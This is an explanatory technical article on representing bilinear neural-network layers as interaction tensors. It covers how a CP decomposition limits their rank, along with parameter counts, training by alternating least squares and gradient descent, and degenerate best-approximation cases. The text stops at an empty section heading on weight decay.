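# CP decomposition as a low-rank constraint on neural network weights: accuracy, training speed and localised factors

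## What is an interaction tensor?

An interaction tensor is a three-way array that describes a neural network layer which multiplies its inputs together in pairs. Each entry is the weight of one pair of inputs in one output. A layer with two inputs and one output needs four such weights, while a layer in a large language model would need tens of billions. The tensor is useful in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, because it fully describes the layer's computation in a form that linear algebra can analyse. It is usually too large to store, so in practice it is represented as a sum of simple terms. A canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition is one such sum, and limiting the number of terms restricts what the layer can compute.

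### Vectors, outer products and rank

A vector is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in an image. A matrix is a table of numbers with two indices, row and column. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. In *Tensor Cookbook*, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2026) call the number of indices the order of the tensor and each index position a mode, so a vector has order one and a matrix has order two. A tensor of order three is easiest to picture as a stack of matrices of the same size.

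The outer product of two vectors a and b is the matrix abᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. If a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 4), the rows of abᵀ are (3, 4) and (6, 8), which are both multiples of b. A nonzero matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has rank one, and the rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A large matrix with low rank can be described with far fewer numbers than it has entries. For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but if its rank is 5, it can be rebuilt from ten vectors of length 1,000.

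Three vectors a, b and c have an outer product too, the three-way array with entries aᵢbⱼcₖ. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, call it a canonical rank-one tensor. (Some authors also write "rank-three tensor" for any array with three indices. That usage has nothing to do with counting outer products.)

### The bilinear layer

An ordinary layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. ReLU, a common choice, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix.

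A bilinear layer gets its nonlinearity from multiplication. It applies two matrices L and R to the same input, multiplies the two resulting vectors entry by entry (the symbol for this is ⊙), and applies a third matrix D to the product:

y = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

If x has d entries and the layer has h hidden units, L and R each have h rows and d columns. D has one row per output and h columns.

A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without the nonlinear function that is normally applied to one of the two projections before they are multiplied. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed it as an easier-to-analyse replacement for the ordinary layers in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. He argued that the mathematics is much simpler and the loss of performance is small. For the second claim he relied on Noam Shazeer's 2020 experiments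 at about 120 million parameters, in which bilinear layers did at least as well per parameter as ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU, a gated variant that many strong open models use. Sharkey left open whether this holds at larger scales.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the gap again with six-layer transformers of roughly 30 million parameters, trained on a corpus of simple stories. After equal amounts of data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 against 1.321 for SwiGLU (lower is better). After equal training time, the figures were 1.337 and 1.336. They also gradually removed the nonlinear function from the gates of a trained 1.1-billion-parameter model during further training. This raised the loss by about 0.05 relative to a control run, and the difference was still shrinking when they stopped.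 The switch therefore seems to raise the loss only slightly at these sizes, though leading models are much larger.

### From the layer to the tensor

Write lₐ and rₐ for row a of L and row a of R, each as a column vector. Hidden unit a computes two dot products and multiplies them. A dot product comes out the same in either order, so

(lₐᵀx)(rₐᵀx) = xᵀ(lₐrₐᵀ)x

with an outer product in the middle. Output k is a sum of hidden units with weights Dₖₐ, and therefore

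yₖ = xᵀQₖx, where Qₖ = Σₐ Dₖₐ lₐrₐᵀ

The quadratic form xᵀQx is the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j, where Qᵢⱼ weights the product of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ. Qₖ is the interaction matrix of output k. Its diagonal entries weight the squares of single inputs, and its off-diagonal entries weight the products of different inputs.

Each output has one interaction matrix, and stacking these matrices gives the interaction tensor, with entries Tₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ DₖₐLₐᵢRₐⱼ. The tensor is therefore already a sum of h outer products of three vectors. Sharkey derived the tensor for the product Lx ⊙ Rx alone, so each of his slices corresponds to a hidden unit. Pearce and colleagues usually include D, which gives one slice per output.

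An interaction matrix can be computed for any direction u in the output space, not just for a single output, by taking the weighted sum Σₖ uₖQₖ. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), the advantage is that u can be a direction with a known meaning, such as the one that raises a classifier's score for a particular digit.

Layers often add constants (biases) to Lx and Rx. These fit the same scheme if x gets one extra entry that always equals 1, because the interaction of an ordinary input with that entry supplies a linear term. Without biases, the layer gives the same output for x and −x, because every term is a product of two inputs. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and saw no harm, but they needed them for a network that compared an image with a fixed target and applied a threshold to the similarity.

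### Symmetrisation and eigenvectors

An interaction matrix Q has more entries than it takes to specify the function. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the entries Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ multiply the same quantity, and only their sum affects the output. Q is the sum of a symmetric part S = ½(Q + Qᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Qᵀ). Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its transpose, xᵀAᵀx. Since Aᵀ = −A, it also equals −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. Replacing Q with S, which is called symmetrising Q, therefore leaves every output unchanged and reduces the free entries per output from d² to d(d+1)/2.

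Symmetric matrices have a convenient decomposition. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without turning it, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. A symmetric matrix with d rows always has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length one, with real eigenvalues, and it equals the sum of the matrices λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ. In the quadratic form this gives

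xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

Each term is the squared dot product of the input with one eigenvector v, multiplied by its eigenvalue. There are no cross terms between different eigenvectors, so the contributions add. Because of the square, the sign of v is arbitrary. If v is a pattern of positive and negative pixels, an image that matches only the positive part gives a large term, and so does one that matches only the negative part. If an image matches both, the two parts cancel in the dot product.

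Keeping only the k terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the best rank-k approximation to S. Few terms mattered in a network that Pearce and colleagues trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were of appreciable size, even though the network was trained without a low-rank constraint.

The method is limited to one output direction at a time. The eigenvectors for the digit 3 are perpendicular to each other, but they can overlap with those for the digit 8, and the ten separate lists do not form a single compact description of the layer.

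### A case with two inputs

Let the layer have two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, with L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 4. Then Lx = x₁ and Rx = x₂, and the output is y = 4x₁x₂.

The interaction matrix Q has the rows (0, 4) and (0, 0). Swapping L and R would move the 4 to the opposite corner and leave the function as it was. The symmetric part S splits the difference, with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0). Multiplying S by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−2, 2), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −2. After division by √2, which brings both to length one, the decomposition reads

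y = 2((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 2((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²

For x = (3, 1) this is 16 − 4 = 12, the same as 4 · 3 · 1.

Here Q has rank one and S has rank two. A single hidden unit generally needs two eigenvectors, one with a positive eigenvalue and one with a negative eigenvalue. Each row of L and R uses only one input, but each eigenvector combines both.

### Why a ReLU layer has no interaction tensor

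In a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), raising x₁ from 0 to 3 raises the output by 3 if x₂ is 0, but changes nothing if x₂ is −5. With a hundred inputs, the effect of each depends on the sum of the other ninety-nine, which no fixed weight for a pair of inputs can express.

A ReLU unit cannot equal a quadratic form, because doubling the input doubles the unit's output but multiplies a quadratic form by four. Adding linear, cubic or higher terms would not make them equal, because the unit is zero on half of the input space, and a polynomial that is zero on a half-space is zero everywhere.

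Sharkey compares how well ReLU and bilinear layers can be explained. Both layers apply a linear map, then multiply each entry of the result by the matching entry of a "modifier" vector. For ReLU, the modifier consists of ones and zeros, and the only general way to find it is to run the layer and see which entries it keeps, which is circular if the aim is to explain the layer. For a bilinear layer, the modifier is Lx, a linear function of the input x. The layer's interactions are therefore a sum over pairs of input entries, and each pair can be studied separately from the weights.

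A ReLU layer can still have a good quadratic approximation. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) fitted quadratic functions to a ReLU network with one hidden layer that they had trained on MNIST. The fits accounted for over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on synthetic inputs that imitate the statistics of the digit images. But such a fit depends on the assumed input distribution, and its tensor doesn't capture the remaining variance, whereas the tensor of a bilinear layer is exact on every input.

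### The size problem

Belrose and Rigg also ran into the main practical obstacle, which is size. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and so 307,720 distinct products of two pixels. Solving directly for the best quadratic would have required a matrix with about 95 billion entries, too many to fit on a high-end graphics processor. Instead, they started from a cruder assumption about the inputs and improved the result by gradient descent.

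The interaction tensor grows with the square of the input dimension. In a layer that reads MNIST pixels, each output has 784² entries, or about 615,000, before symmetrisation. Doubling the width and height of the images quadruples the number of pixels and multiplies the number of entries by sixteen. In a language model, a layer has as many outputs as inputs, so the growth is cubic. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, uses vectors of length 4,096. Tarasov and colleagues calculate that if its layers were bilinear, each layer's tensor would have 4,096³ entries, or about 69 billion. Eigenvectors avoid part of this problem because they require only one interaction matrix at a time.

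A full tensor, with every entry free, is therefore practical only for small inputs. Larger layers need a compressed form, and a CP decomposition with few terms compresses the tensor severely. This may reduce accuracy if the task needs more kinds of interaction than the decomposition has terms. Having fewer weights also doesn't guarantee faster training, since the network can take more steps to learn or run slower per step. A further question is whether the vectors in the decomposition concentrate on a few inputs or one region of an image, whereas eigenvectors, which must be perpendicular to each other, may spread over all of it.

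## How does a CP decomposition limit the rank of the weights?

A CP decomposition writes a three-way array T as a sum of R outer products:

T = Σᵣ aᵣ∘bᵣ∘cᵣ, for r = 1, …, R

Here ∘ is the outer product, so the entries are Tₖᵢⱼ = Σᵣ aₖᵣbᵢᵣcⱼᵣ, where aₖᵣ is entry k of the vector aᵣ. Each term of the sum is a component, and the three vectors in a term are its factors. In an interaction tensor, aᵣ has one entry per output, while bᵣ and cᵣ have one entry per input. The CP rank of T is the smallest R for which the sum equals T.

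Every tensor has a CP decomposition if the number of terms, R, can be as large as necessary, so writing the weights in this form doesn't by itself restrict them. The constraint comes from fixing R before training and learning only the factors. The resulting weight tensor then has CP rank at most R, whatever values the factors take.

### The hidden width is the imposed rank

Since R now stands for the number of components, the bilinear layer needs new letters. Let A be its output matrix (previously D), and let Bᵀ and Cᵀ be the two matrices that multiply the input (previously L and R). The columns of A, B and C are the factors aᵣ, bᵣ and cᵣ. Output k is then

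yₖ = Σᵣ aₖᵣ (bᵣᵀx)(cᵣᵀx)

and the layer's interaction tensor, with its one outer product per hidden unit, is exactly the CP decomposition above. Hidden unit r is component r: bᵣ and cᵣ are its two sets of input weights, and aᵣ holds its output weights.

The hidden width of a bilinear layer therefore already limits the CP rank of its weights. The rank can be lower than the width. For example, two hidden units with the same input factors b and c merge into one component whose output factor is the sum of theirs.

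Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) note in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* that a bilinear layer is less expressive than an unrestricted map of the same kind. How much less depends on the layer's width, R. With 784 inputs and ten outputs, R = 7,840 is enough to represent every possible interaction tensor, up to the antisymmetric parts, which don't affect the output. This is because each of the ten symmetric interaction matrices is a sum of at most 784 terms λvvᵀ, and each term can have its own component.

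Layers that look wide can still have far fewer hidden units than they would need to represent every quadratic map. The small transformers of Pearce and colleagues use vectors of length 512 and 2,048 hidden units. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) gives a formula for the rank of a typical tensor. By this formula, a random 512 × 512 × 512 tensor almost surely has a CP rank of at least 87,496. Some of that rank goes to antisymmetric parts, which don't affect a quadratic map, but even without them a count of free parameters gives a required rank above 43,000. These layers therefore cannot represent most quadratic maps, although language modelling may well need none of the maps they miss.

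### At most 2R eigenvectors per output

The interaction matrix of output k is

Qₖ = Σᵣ aₖᵣ bᵣcᵣᵀ

Qₖ is a sum of R matrices, each of rank at most one, so its rank is at most R. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its rank, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the symmetrised matrix Sₖ = ½(Qₖ + Qₖᵀ) has rank at most 2R. The same bounds hold for any output direction u, because its interaction matrix has the same form with uᵀaᵣ in place of aₖᵣ.

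With R = 64, each interaction matrix of an MNIST layer therefore has at most 128 eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, out of 784. The layer that computes 4x₁x₂ reaches the limit of two such eigenvectors per hidden unit, because it has one hidden unit and needs two eigenvectors.

The signs of the eigenvalues give a slightly sharper limit. Any product of two dot products is a difference of two squares:

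(bᵀx)(cᵀx) = ¼((b + c)ᵀx)² − ¼((b − c)ᵀx)²

Each component thus contributes at most one positive and one negative square, so Sₖ has at most R positive and R negative eigenvalues. A layer with 784 inputs and R = 400 can't compute the sum of all squared pixels, because the interaction matrix of that sum has 784 positive eigenvalues, even though 2R is larger than 784. For this layer, 784 is the smallest R that allows a single output to have any symmetric interaction matrix.

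### What sharing adds

A layer could also have a low-rank interaction matrix for each output without being a short CP decomposition. The difference is that in a CP decomposition all outputs use the same input factors. Borsoi and colleagues write this as a joint factorisation of the slices, which for an interaction tensor reads

Qₖ = B diag(aₖ₁, …, aₖᵣ) Cᵀ, with R entries on the diagonal

B and C are the same for every k, and only the diagonal matrix between them changes. This matrix can strengthen, weaken, reverse or remove a shared component for each output, but it can't add a new one.

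All outputs together therefore depend on the input only through 2R dot products. At R = 64, the layer reduces an image of 784 pixels to 128 numbers and computes all ten class scores from these. Ten separate interaction matrices, each of rank 128, could together use up to 1,280 directions, enough to cover all 784 input dimensions.

The number of components also limits the output side. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) proves that however one unfolds a CP tensor into a matrix, the rank of the matrix is at most the number of components. Applied to the matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, this means that if a layer has fewer components than outputs, some outputs are fixed linear combinations of the others. With ten digit classes and R = 64, the limit forces no such redundancy. In a language model with thousands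 of outputs per layer, the same R would confine each layer's output to 64 dimensions.

*Multi-output Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (Blondel, Niculae and colleagues, 2017) compares shared and separate factors. Each of m classes has an interaction matrix built from k vectors of length d. Using separate vectors for each class requires m(dk + k) parameters, while sharing one set across classes requires dk + mk. With ten classes, 784 pixels and k = 64, sharing reduces the number of parameters from 502,400 to 50,816.

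They also point out that penalising the rank of each class's matrix doesn't make the classes share vectors. They expect that looking for common vectors after training would reduce accuracy, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best ones. Their method adds one vector at a time, choosing each for its usefulness across all classes.

Sharing components works well when the outputs depend on similar combinations of inputs, as is presumably true of digits with common strokes. If the combinations are unrelated, only R components are available to represent them all.

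### Counting parameters

In a layer with 784 pixels and ten classes, each ordinary component has 10 + 784 + 784 = 1,578 numbers. The symmetric form in the last row uses one input factor per component instead of two.

| Form of the weights | Free parameters | Number (at R = 64 for CP) |
|---|---|---|
| Full tensor | 10 × 784² | 6,146,560 |
| Full tensor, symmetrised | 10 × 784 × 785 / 2 | 3,077,200 |
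| Ordinary CP | 1,578R | 100,992 |
| Symmetric CP | 794R | 50,816 |

At R = 64, the ordinary CP form has 1.6% as many parameters as the full tensor. Nearly half of the full tensor is redundant, so the symmetrised tensor is a fairer comparison, and the CP form has 3.3% as many parameters as that. The CP form has fewer parameters than the full tensor up to R = 3,895, and fewer than the symmetrised tensor up to R = 1,950, where the difference is only 100 parameters.

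Some of the CP parameters are redundant. Doubling bᵣ and halving cᵣ leaves the component unchanged, and aᵣ can be rescaled in the same way, so each component has only 1,576 degrees of freedom. Dividing 3,077,200 by 1,576 gives about 1,952.5, so almost all quadratic functions of the image cannot be represented with fewer than 1,953 components. A CP form that saves parameters therefore excludes nearly everything the full tensor could represent, and it can work well only if the functions that matter are among the few it keeps.

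### Tying the two input factors

The symmetric form sets cᵣ equal to bᵣ:

T = Σᵣ aᵣ∘bᵣ∘bᵣ, so that yₖ = Σᵣ aₖᵣ(bᵣᵀx)²

Every interaction matrix is now symmetric from the start and has rank at most R instead of 2R. The tensor is only partially symmetric, since the output factor stays free. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses this symmetry to avoid duplicate weights for the same product of two inputs. Dooms and colleagues instead train with two different factors and symmetrise the tensor afterwards.

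The ordinary form is more general than the symmetric form at the same R, because it includes the case cᵣ = bᵣ. This advantage nearly disappears when the two forms have the same number of parameters. By the difference-of-squares identity, an ordinary component equals two symmetric components with opposite weights, so 2R symmetric components can represent any R ordinary ones, using 1,588R parameters instead of 1,578R. An experiment that compares the two forms at the same R therefore gives the ordinary form about twice as many parameters, which could explain part of any advantage it shows.

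The ordinary and symmetric forms also have different factors. In the ordinary form, 4x₁x₂ is one component whose factors each involve a single input. A symmetric form needs at least one factor that mixes the two inputs, because squares of single inputs contain no x₁x₂ term. If an output depends on two distant image patches occurring together, an ordinary component can use a separate factor for each patch, while a symmetric component has to cover both with the same factor.

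### Tucker, tensor trains and sparsity

The Tucker decomposition is another low-rank format. Like CP, it expresses the tensor through a limited set of directions in each mode, but it adds a small core tensor with a weight for every combination of directions. If the output mode stays uncompressed, the interaction matrices are Qₖ = VGₖWᵀ, where V and W contain the input directions and Gₖ is the core's slice for output k. CP is the special case in which every Gₖ is diagonal. With 64 directions on each side, both formats limit Qₖ to rank 64, but the ten matrices Gₖ contain 40,960 weights in Tucker and 640 in CP.

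Tucker approximations are also easier to compute than CP approximations. However, Borsoi and colleagues note that Tucker factors aren't unique, since one can rotate the directions in V and undo the rotation in the core. CP factors usually are unique apart from their order and scale, which is a considerable advantage for interpreting them.

A tensor train stores one small array per mode and multiplies them in a chain. This is useful for tensors with many modes, where a Tucker core would grow exponentially. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015), where all classes share one set of CP vectors, the number of CP components needed to represent a typical tensor also grows exponentially with the number of modes. An interaction tensor has only three modes, so neither problem is severe.

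A low CP rank is also different from sparsity, which means having few nonzero weights. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that any invertible linear change of the input coordinates preserves a limit on the number of components but does not, in general, preserve sparsity. If x = Mz, then bᵣᵀx = (Mᵀbᵣ)ᵀz, so each component stays a single component with different factors. However, the single product x₁x₂ becomes z₁² − z₂² when x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂, and a change that mixes all 784 pixels can turn it into a sum of 307,720 products.

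The limit R can't by itself favour localised factors, which sit in one region of the image, because it applies equally to an image and to an invertible scrambling of it in which every number depends on every pixel. Any preference for localised factors must come from the data or from the way the model is trained.

### From data analysis to trained weights

Frank Hitchcock introduced the decomposition in 1927. In 1970, Carroll and Chang rediscovered it in psychometrics and called it CANDECOMP, and Harshman rediscovered it in phonetics and called it PARAFAC. The initials of these two names also give "CP". They used it to analyse existing arrays of data. Researchers only began learning the factors directly, as the parameters of a predictive model, much later.

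Factorisation machines, which Steffen Rendle proposed in 2010, predict a single number, such as a user's rating of a film. The weight of each pair of inputs is the dot product of two short learned vectors, one for each input. Most pairs of user and film never occur in the data, so a model with a separate weight for every pair could not learn the weights of those pairs. The low rank solves this, because the model can learn each input's vector from other pairs that do occur. Polynomial networks, which Livni and colleagues proposed in 2014, use hidden units that square their input. *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (2016) treats learning either model as estimating a low-rank symmetric tensor.

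Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Factorized Bilinear Models for Image Recognition*, brought the constraint into the layers of image classifiers. Each output has the form

y = b + wᵀx + xᵀFᵀFx

with its own matrix F of k rows. For a final layer with 512 inputs, 1,000 classes and k = 20, the interaction weights shrink from 262 million to about 10 million. There is no sharing, so as a single CP decomposition this layer would have 20,000 components, each connected to one class. The form has another restriction that has nothing to do with the size of k. Since xᵀFᵀFx is the squared length of Fx, the interaction term is never negative and can't represent even x₁x₂. Factorisation machines avoid this because they leave out the squares of single inputs.

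Blondel and colleagues then shared the factors across classes and gave each class its own weights, which could be positive or negative. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, learned a symmetric CP form by ordinary gradient descent and extended it to products of three or more inputs. In their multi-class version, all classes share the vectors for the products, but each class weights them separately. They acknowledge that the rank a problem requires can, in the worst case, grow polynomially with the number of inputs. Their theoretical guarantees assume that it doesn't, and that the weights of successive components decrease exponentially.

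*Tensor Polynomial Additive Model* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also factorises the factors themselves. If a factor for a 28 × 28 image is the outer product of a column pattern and a row pattern, it needs 56 numbers instead of 784. This is a much stronger assumption than a low CP rank, because one such factor can't follow a diagonal stroke. The model relaxes this assumption by allowing each factor to be a sum of several outer products.

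The most recent work applies the constraint to probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. Oldfield and colleagues use symmetric CP terms in probes that detect harmful requests, and Lee and Kondor use CP probes because their form doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Imposed rank and effective rank

A model can also have a low effective rank when it is trained without a rank constraint. The effective rank is the number of components or eigenvectors that must be kept after training to preserve the model's performance. It can be far below the width, as in the MNIST networks of Pearce and colleagues.

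Training choices also affect the rank of the weights. Pearce and colleagues estimated the number of important eigenvalues with the ratio (Σ|λᵢ|)²/Σλᵢ², which equals n when n eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered this estimate. They describe the effect of adding noise to the images inconsistently, reporting a lower rank with more noise in the main text but more important eigenvectors in the appendix that contains the measurements. Narrower models tended to stay at a lower rank, so the imposed limit seems to affect the rank even when the model doesn't need all of it.

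The apparent rank of a layer also depends on how it is measured. Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer bilinear network on photographs of house numbers and could remove about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy. When they analysed each layer separately, the effective number of dimensions at the four connections between layers was between 83 and 229. When they took the rest of the network into account, it was between 2 and 13. These are numbers of directions that pass between layers, not of CP components. A layer can evidently look high-rank because of weights that hardly affect the final output.

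Training does not always produce a low effective rank. *Implicit Regularization with Polynomial Growth in Deep Tensor Factorization* (2022) reports more than 1,500 runs in which a factorised model was trained to reconstruct a tensor from 20% of its entries. It measures effective CP rank as the number of components with a norm above 1 at the end of training. Models that built each component from several layers of factors settled close to the true rank. Shallow models mostly ended at a high rank, and their results varied widely with the initial weights. These experiments involved filling in missing data, so the results may not carry over to classifiers, but they are a reason not to rely on training alone to keep the rank down.

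Effective rank counts eigenvectors per output, while R limits the number of components in the whole layer, so comparing them requires a conversion. A positive and a negative eigenvector of the same output fit into one ordinary component, again by the difference of squares. With R = 64, each of the ten digits could therefore have six positive and six negative eigenvectors to itself, with four components left over. Pearce and colleagues needed only a handful of eigenvectors per digit to come within about 0.01% of full accuracy, so a limit of 64 should be more than enough for MNIST, provided that training finds a good set of factors within that limit.

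## How are the factors trained, and how is the rank chosen?

There are two main ways to get a layer with few components. One is to train an unrestricted layer, fit a CP decomposition with R terms to its weights, and then train the compressed network a little longer to recover lost accuracy (fine-tuning). The other is to fix R in advance and learn the factors by gradient descent from the start. *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls these the pre-train and pre-set methods. It also describes a compromise, in which the network starts unrestricted and is gradually pushed towards low rank during training.

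Bilinear layers normally use the pre-set method, since their weight matrices are already the factors. Fitting a decomposition afterwards makes sense for a full tensor, or for a bilinear layer that is wider than necessary.

### Alternating least squares

The usual aim of a fit is to minimise the sum of squared differences between the entries of the trained tensor T and those of the decomposition. No formula gives the best A, B and C directly, because the three matrices multiply each other. But if two of them stay fixed, the decomposition is linear in the third, and finding the best third matrix is an ordinary linear regression. Alternating least squares exploits this:

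1. Choose R and starting values for A, B and C, for example random numbers.
2. Keep B and C fixed and solve for the best A.
3. Keep A and C fixed and solve for the best B.
4. Keep A and B fixed and solve for the best C.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error hardly falls any more.

To carry out step 2, flatten T into a matrix T₁ with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. Then flatten each matrix bᵣcᵣᵀ into one long vector, and let M be the matrix that has these R vectors as its columns. By an identity that Rakhshan and Rabusseau prove, the decomposition flattens to AMᵀ. The best A therefore minimises the squared difference between T₁ and AMᵀ, and the solution is

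A = T₁M(MᵀM)⁻¹

if the inverse exists. Steps 3 and 4 work the same way with the modes exchanged.

For a layer with 784 inputs and R = 64, M has 614,656 rows, but MᵀM is only a 64 × 64 matrix. Its entry in row r and column s is (bᵣᵀbₛ)(cᵣᵀcₛ), so a program can compute it without ever building M. If T comes from a wide bilinear layer with factor matrices A′, B′ and C′, the other part of the formula is cheap too:

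T₁M = A′(B′ᵀB ⊙ C′ᵀC)

One can look for a shorter decomposition of a trained bilinear layer even when its full tensor is too large to store.

Each step sets the matrix it updates to its best value, so the error never increases. The procedure can still end at a poor solution, and it can become very slow when two components are nearly parallel, because MᵀM is then almost impossible to invert accurately.

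The squared error is also an imperfect target because it counts the irrelevant antisymmetric parts of the interaction matrices. Comparing only the symmetric parts avoids this, and every step remains a linear regression. The squared error also treats every entry of T as equally important, although some pairs of pixels are almost always black and their weights hardly matter. Fine-tuning helps because it replaces this error with the loss on real data.

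### The gradients of one component

For direct training, consider a single component with factors a, b and c, and write p = bᵀx and q = cᵀx. The component adds pq·a to the output. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, with one entry per output. The chain rule then gives:

- the gradient for a is pq·g
- the gradient for b is (gᵀa)q·x
- the gradient for c is (gᵀa)p·x

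In a full tensor, the gradient for the entry Tₖᵢⱼ is gₖxᵢxⱼ, which depends on the current weights only through g. In a CP layer, the gradient for each factor also contains the other two factors. If two of the three factors are zero, all three gradients are zero and the component never changes. If only a is zero, a can still change, and b and c can change once a is nonzero.

Gradient descent is closely related to alternating least squares. When it minimises the squared error of a fit, the gradient for A is 2(AMᵀ − T₁)M, and setting this to zero gives the formula from step 2. Alternating least squares solves for the best A directly, while gradient descent takes a small step towards it and updates B and C at the same time.

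### Non-convexity, initial scale and free scaling

A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum. If a single layer feeds directly into a standard loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the loss is convex in the entries of T because the outputs are linear in T.

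The training loss is not convex in the factors. Suppose each factor is a single number and the product abc should equal 1. Both (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) achieve this, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0, 1), gives a product of 0. Gradient descent can therefore end in different places depending on where it starts.

The size of the initial weights matters more for CP factors than for a full tensor. Halving all three factors divides the component by eight and, for the same g, divides each gradient by four. If the factors all have length s and the loss keeps pulling them in the same direction, s grows at a rate proportional to s². The time a component takes to reach a useful size is then roughly inversely proportional to the initial length of its factors, so factors that start ten times smaller take about ten times as long. Large initial factors have large gradients, so a step can easily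 overshoot. Optimisers that rescale each gradient, such as Adam, weaken these effects.

A reasonable initial scale gives p, q and the outputs a variance of about 1. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, independent random entries achieve this with variance 1/d in the input factors b and c and variance 1/R in the output factors a. With 784 inputs and R = 64, the standard deviations are 1/28 for the input factors and 1/8 for the output factors.

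The free scaling between the factors of a component also affects training. If b becomes ten times longer and c ten times shorter, the component stays the same, but the gradient for b becomes ten times smaller and the gradient for c ten times larger. Relative to its length, b then moves a hundred times less per step, and c a hundred times more. Gradient descent doesn't correct this imbalance by itself. The dot product of a factor with its gradient is pq(gᵀa) for all three factors, so with small steps their squared lengths change by equal amounts and the differences between them persist.

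### When no best approximation exists

Two facts about matrix rank do not carry over to three-way arrays. A standard calculation gives the rank of a matrix, and dropping the smallest terms of its singular value decomposition gives the best approximation of any lower rank.

Hillar and Lim (2009) prove in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* that computing the CP rank of a three-way tensor is NP-hard. No known algorithm can do this for every tensor in time that grows only polynomially with the tensor's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even finding the best approximation by a single component is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and particular tensors can be easy. For a trained layer, the upper bound R and the lower bound from the rank of the flattened tensor can be far apart, so there is no easy general way to find how many components a trained tensor needs.

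A more surprising problem is that a best approximation with a given number of components may not exist at all. The standard example, which de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, analyse in detail, uses two vectors per mode, a and a′, b and b′, c and c′, where neither vector of a pair is a multiple of the other. The tensor

T = a∘b∘c′ + a∘b′∘c + a′∘b∘c

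has CP rank three. Now take this sequence of tensors with only two components each:

Tₙ = n(a + a′/n)∘(b + b′/n)∘(c + c′/n) − n(a∘b∘c)

Multiplying out the first component gives n(a∘b∘c), T, and terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/n. The second component cancels n(a∘b∘c), so as n grows, Tₙ gets arbitrarily close to T but never equals it. Any two-component approximation can be improved, and the better ones have larger components.

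The same thing can happen in a bilinear layer. Let the layer have four inputs and two outputs, and let the target be

y₁ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ and y₂ = x₁x₂

Three components can compute this exactly, one for each product. Two cannot. Each of the two would have to be a combination of y₁ and y₂, and no combination that includes y₁ is a single product of two dot products. Yet the sequence above gives a layer with two components that comes arbitrarily close:

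y₁ = n(x₁ + x₄/n)(x₂ + x₃/n) − n·x₁x₂ and y₂ = (x₁ + x₄/n)(x₂ + x₃/n)

If all four inputs are 1, the correct outputs are y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 1. At n = 100, the two components contribute 102.01 and −100 to y₁, so y₁ is 2.01 and y₂ is 1.0201. At n = 10,000, they contribute about 10,002 and −10,000, and the errors are a hundred times smaller. Gradient descent on this target can keep lowering the loss forever by making the two components larger and more alike.

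De Silva and Lim prove in general that whenever tensors with at most R components converge to a tensor of higher rank, at least two of the components must grow without limit. Using a different measure of distance between tensors doesn't prevent this. The tensors without a best approximation by two components fill a region of positive volume, so a random tensor has a nonzero chance of being one. No 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank three has a best approximation of rank two. A best approximation is guaranteed to exist only when it uses a single component.

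Diverging components hinder interpretation as well as training. In the example, each component seems to have an enormous effect on y₁, but only the small difference between them matters. A researcher who looked at only one component would misjudge what the layer does.

### What weight decay on the factors penalises

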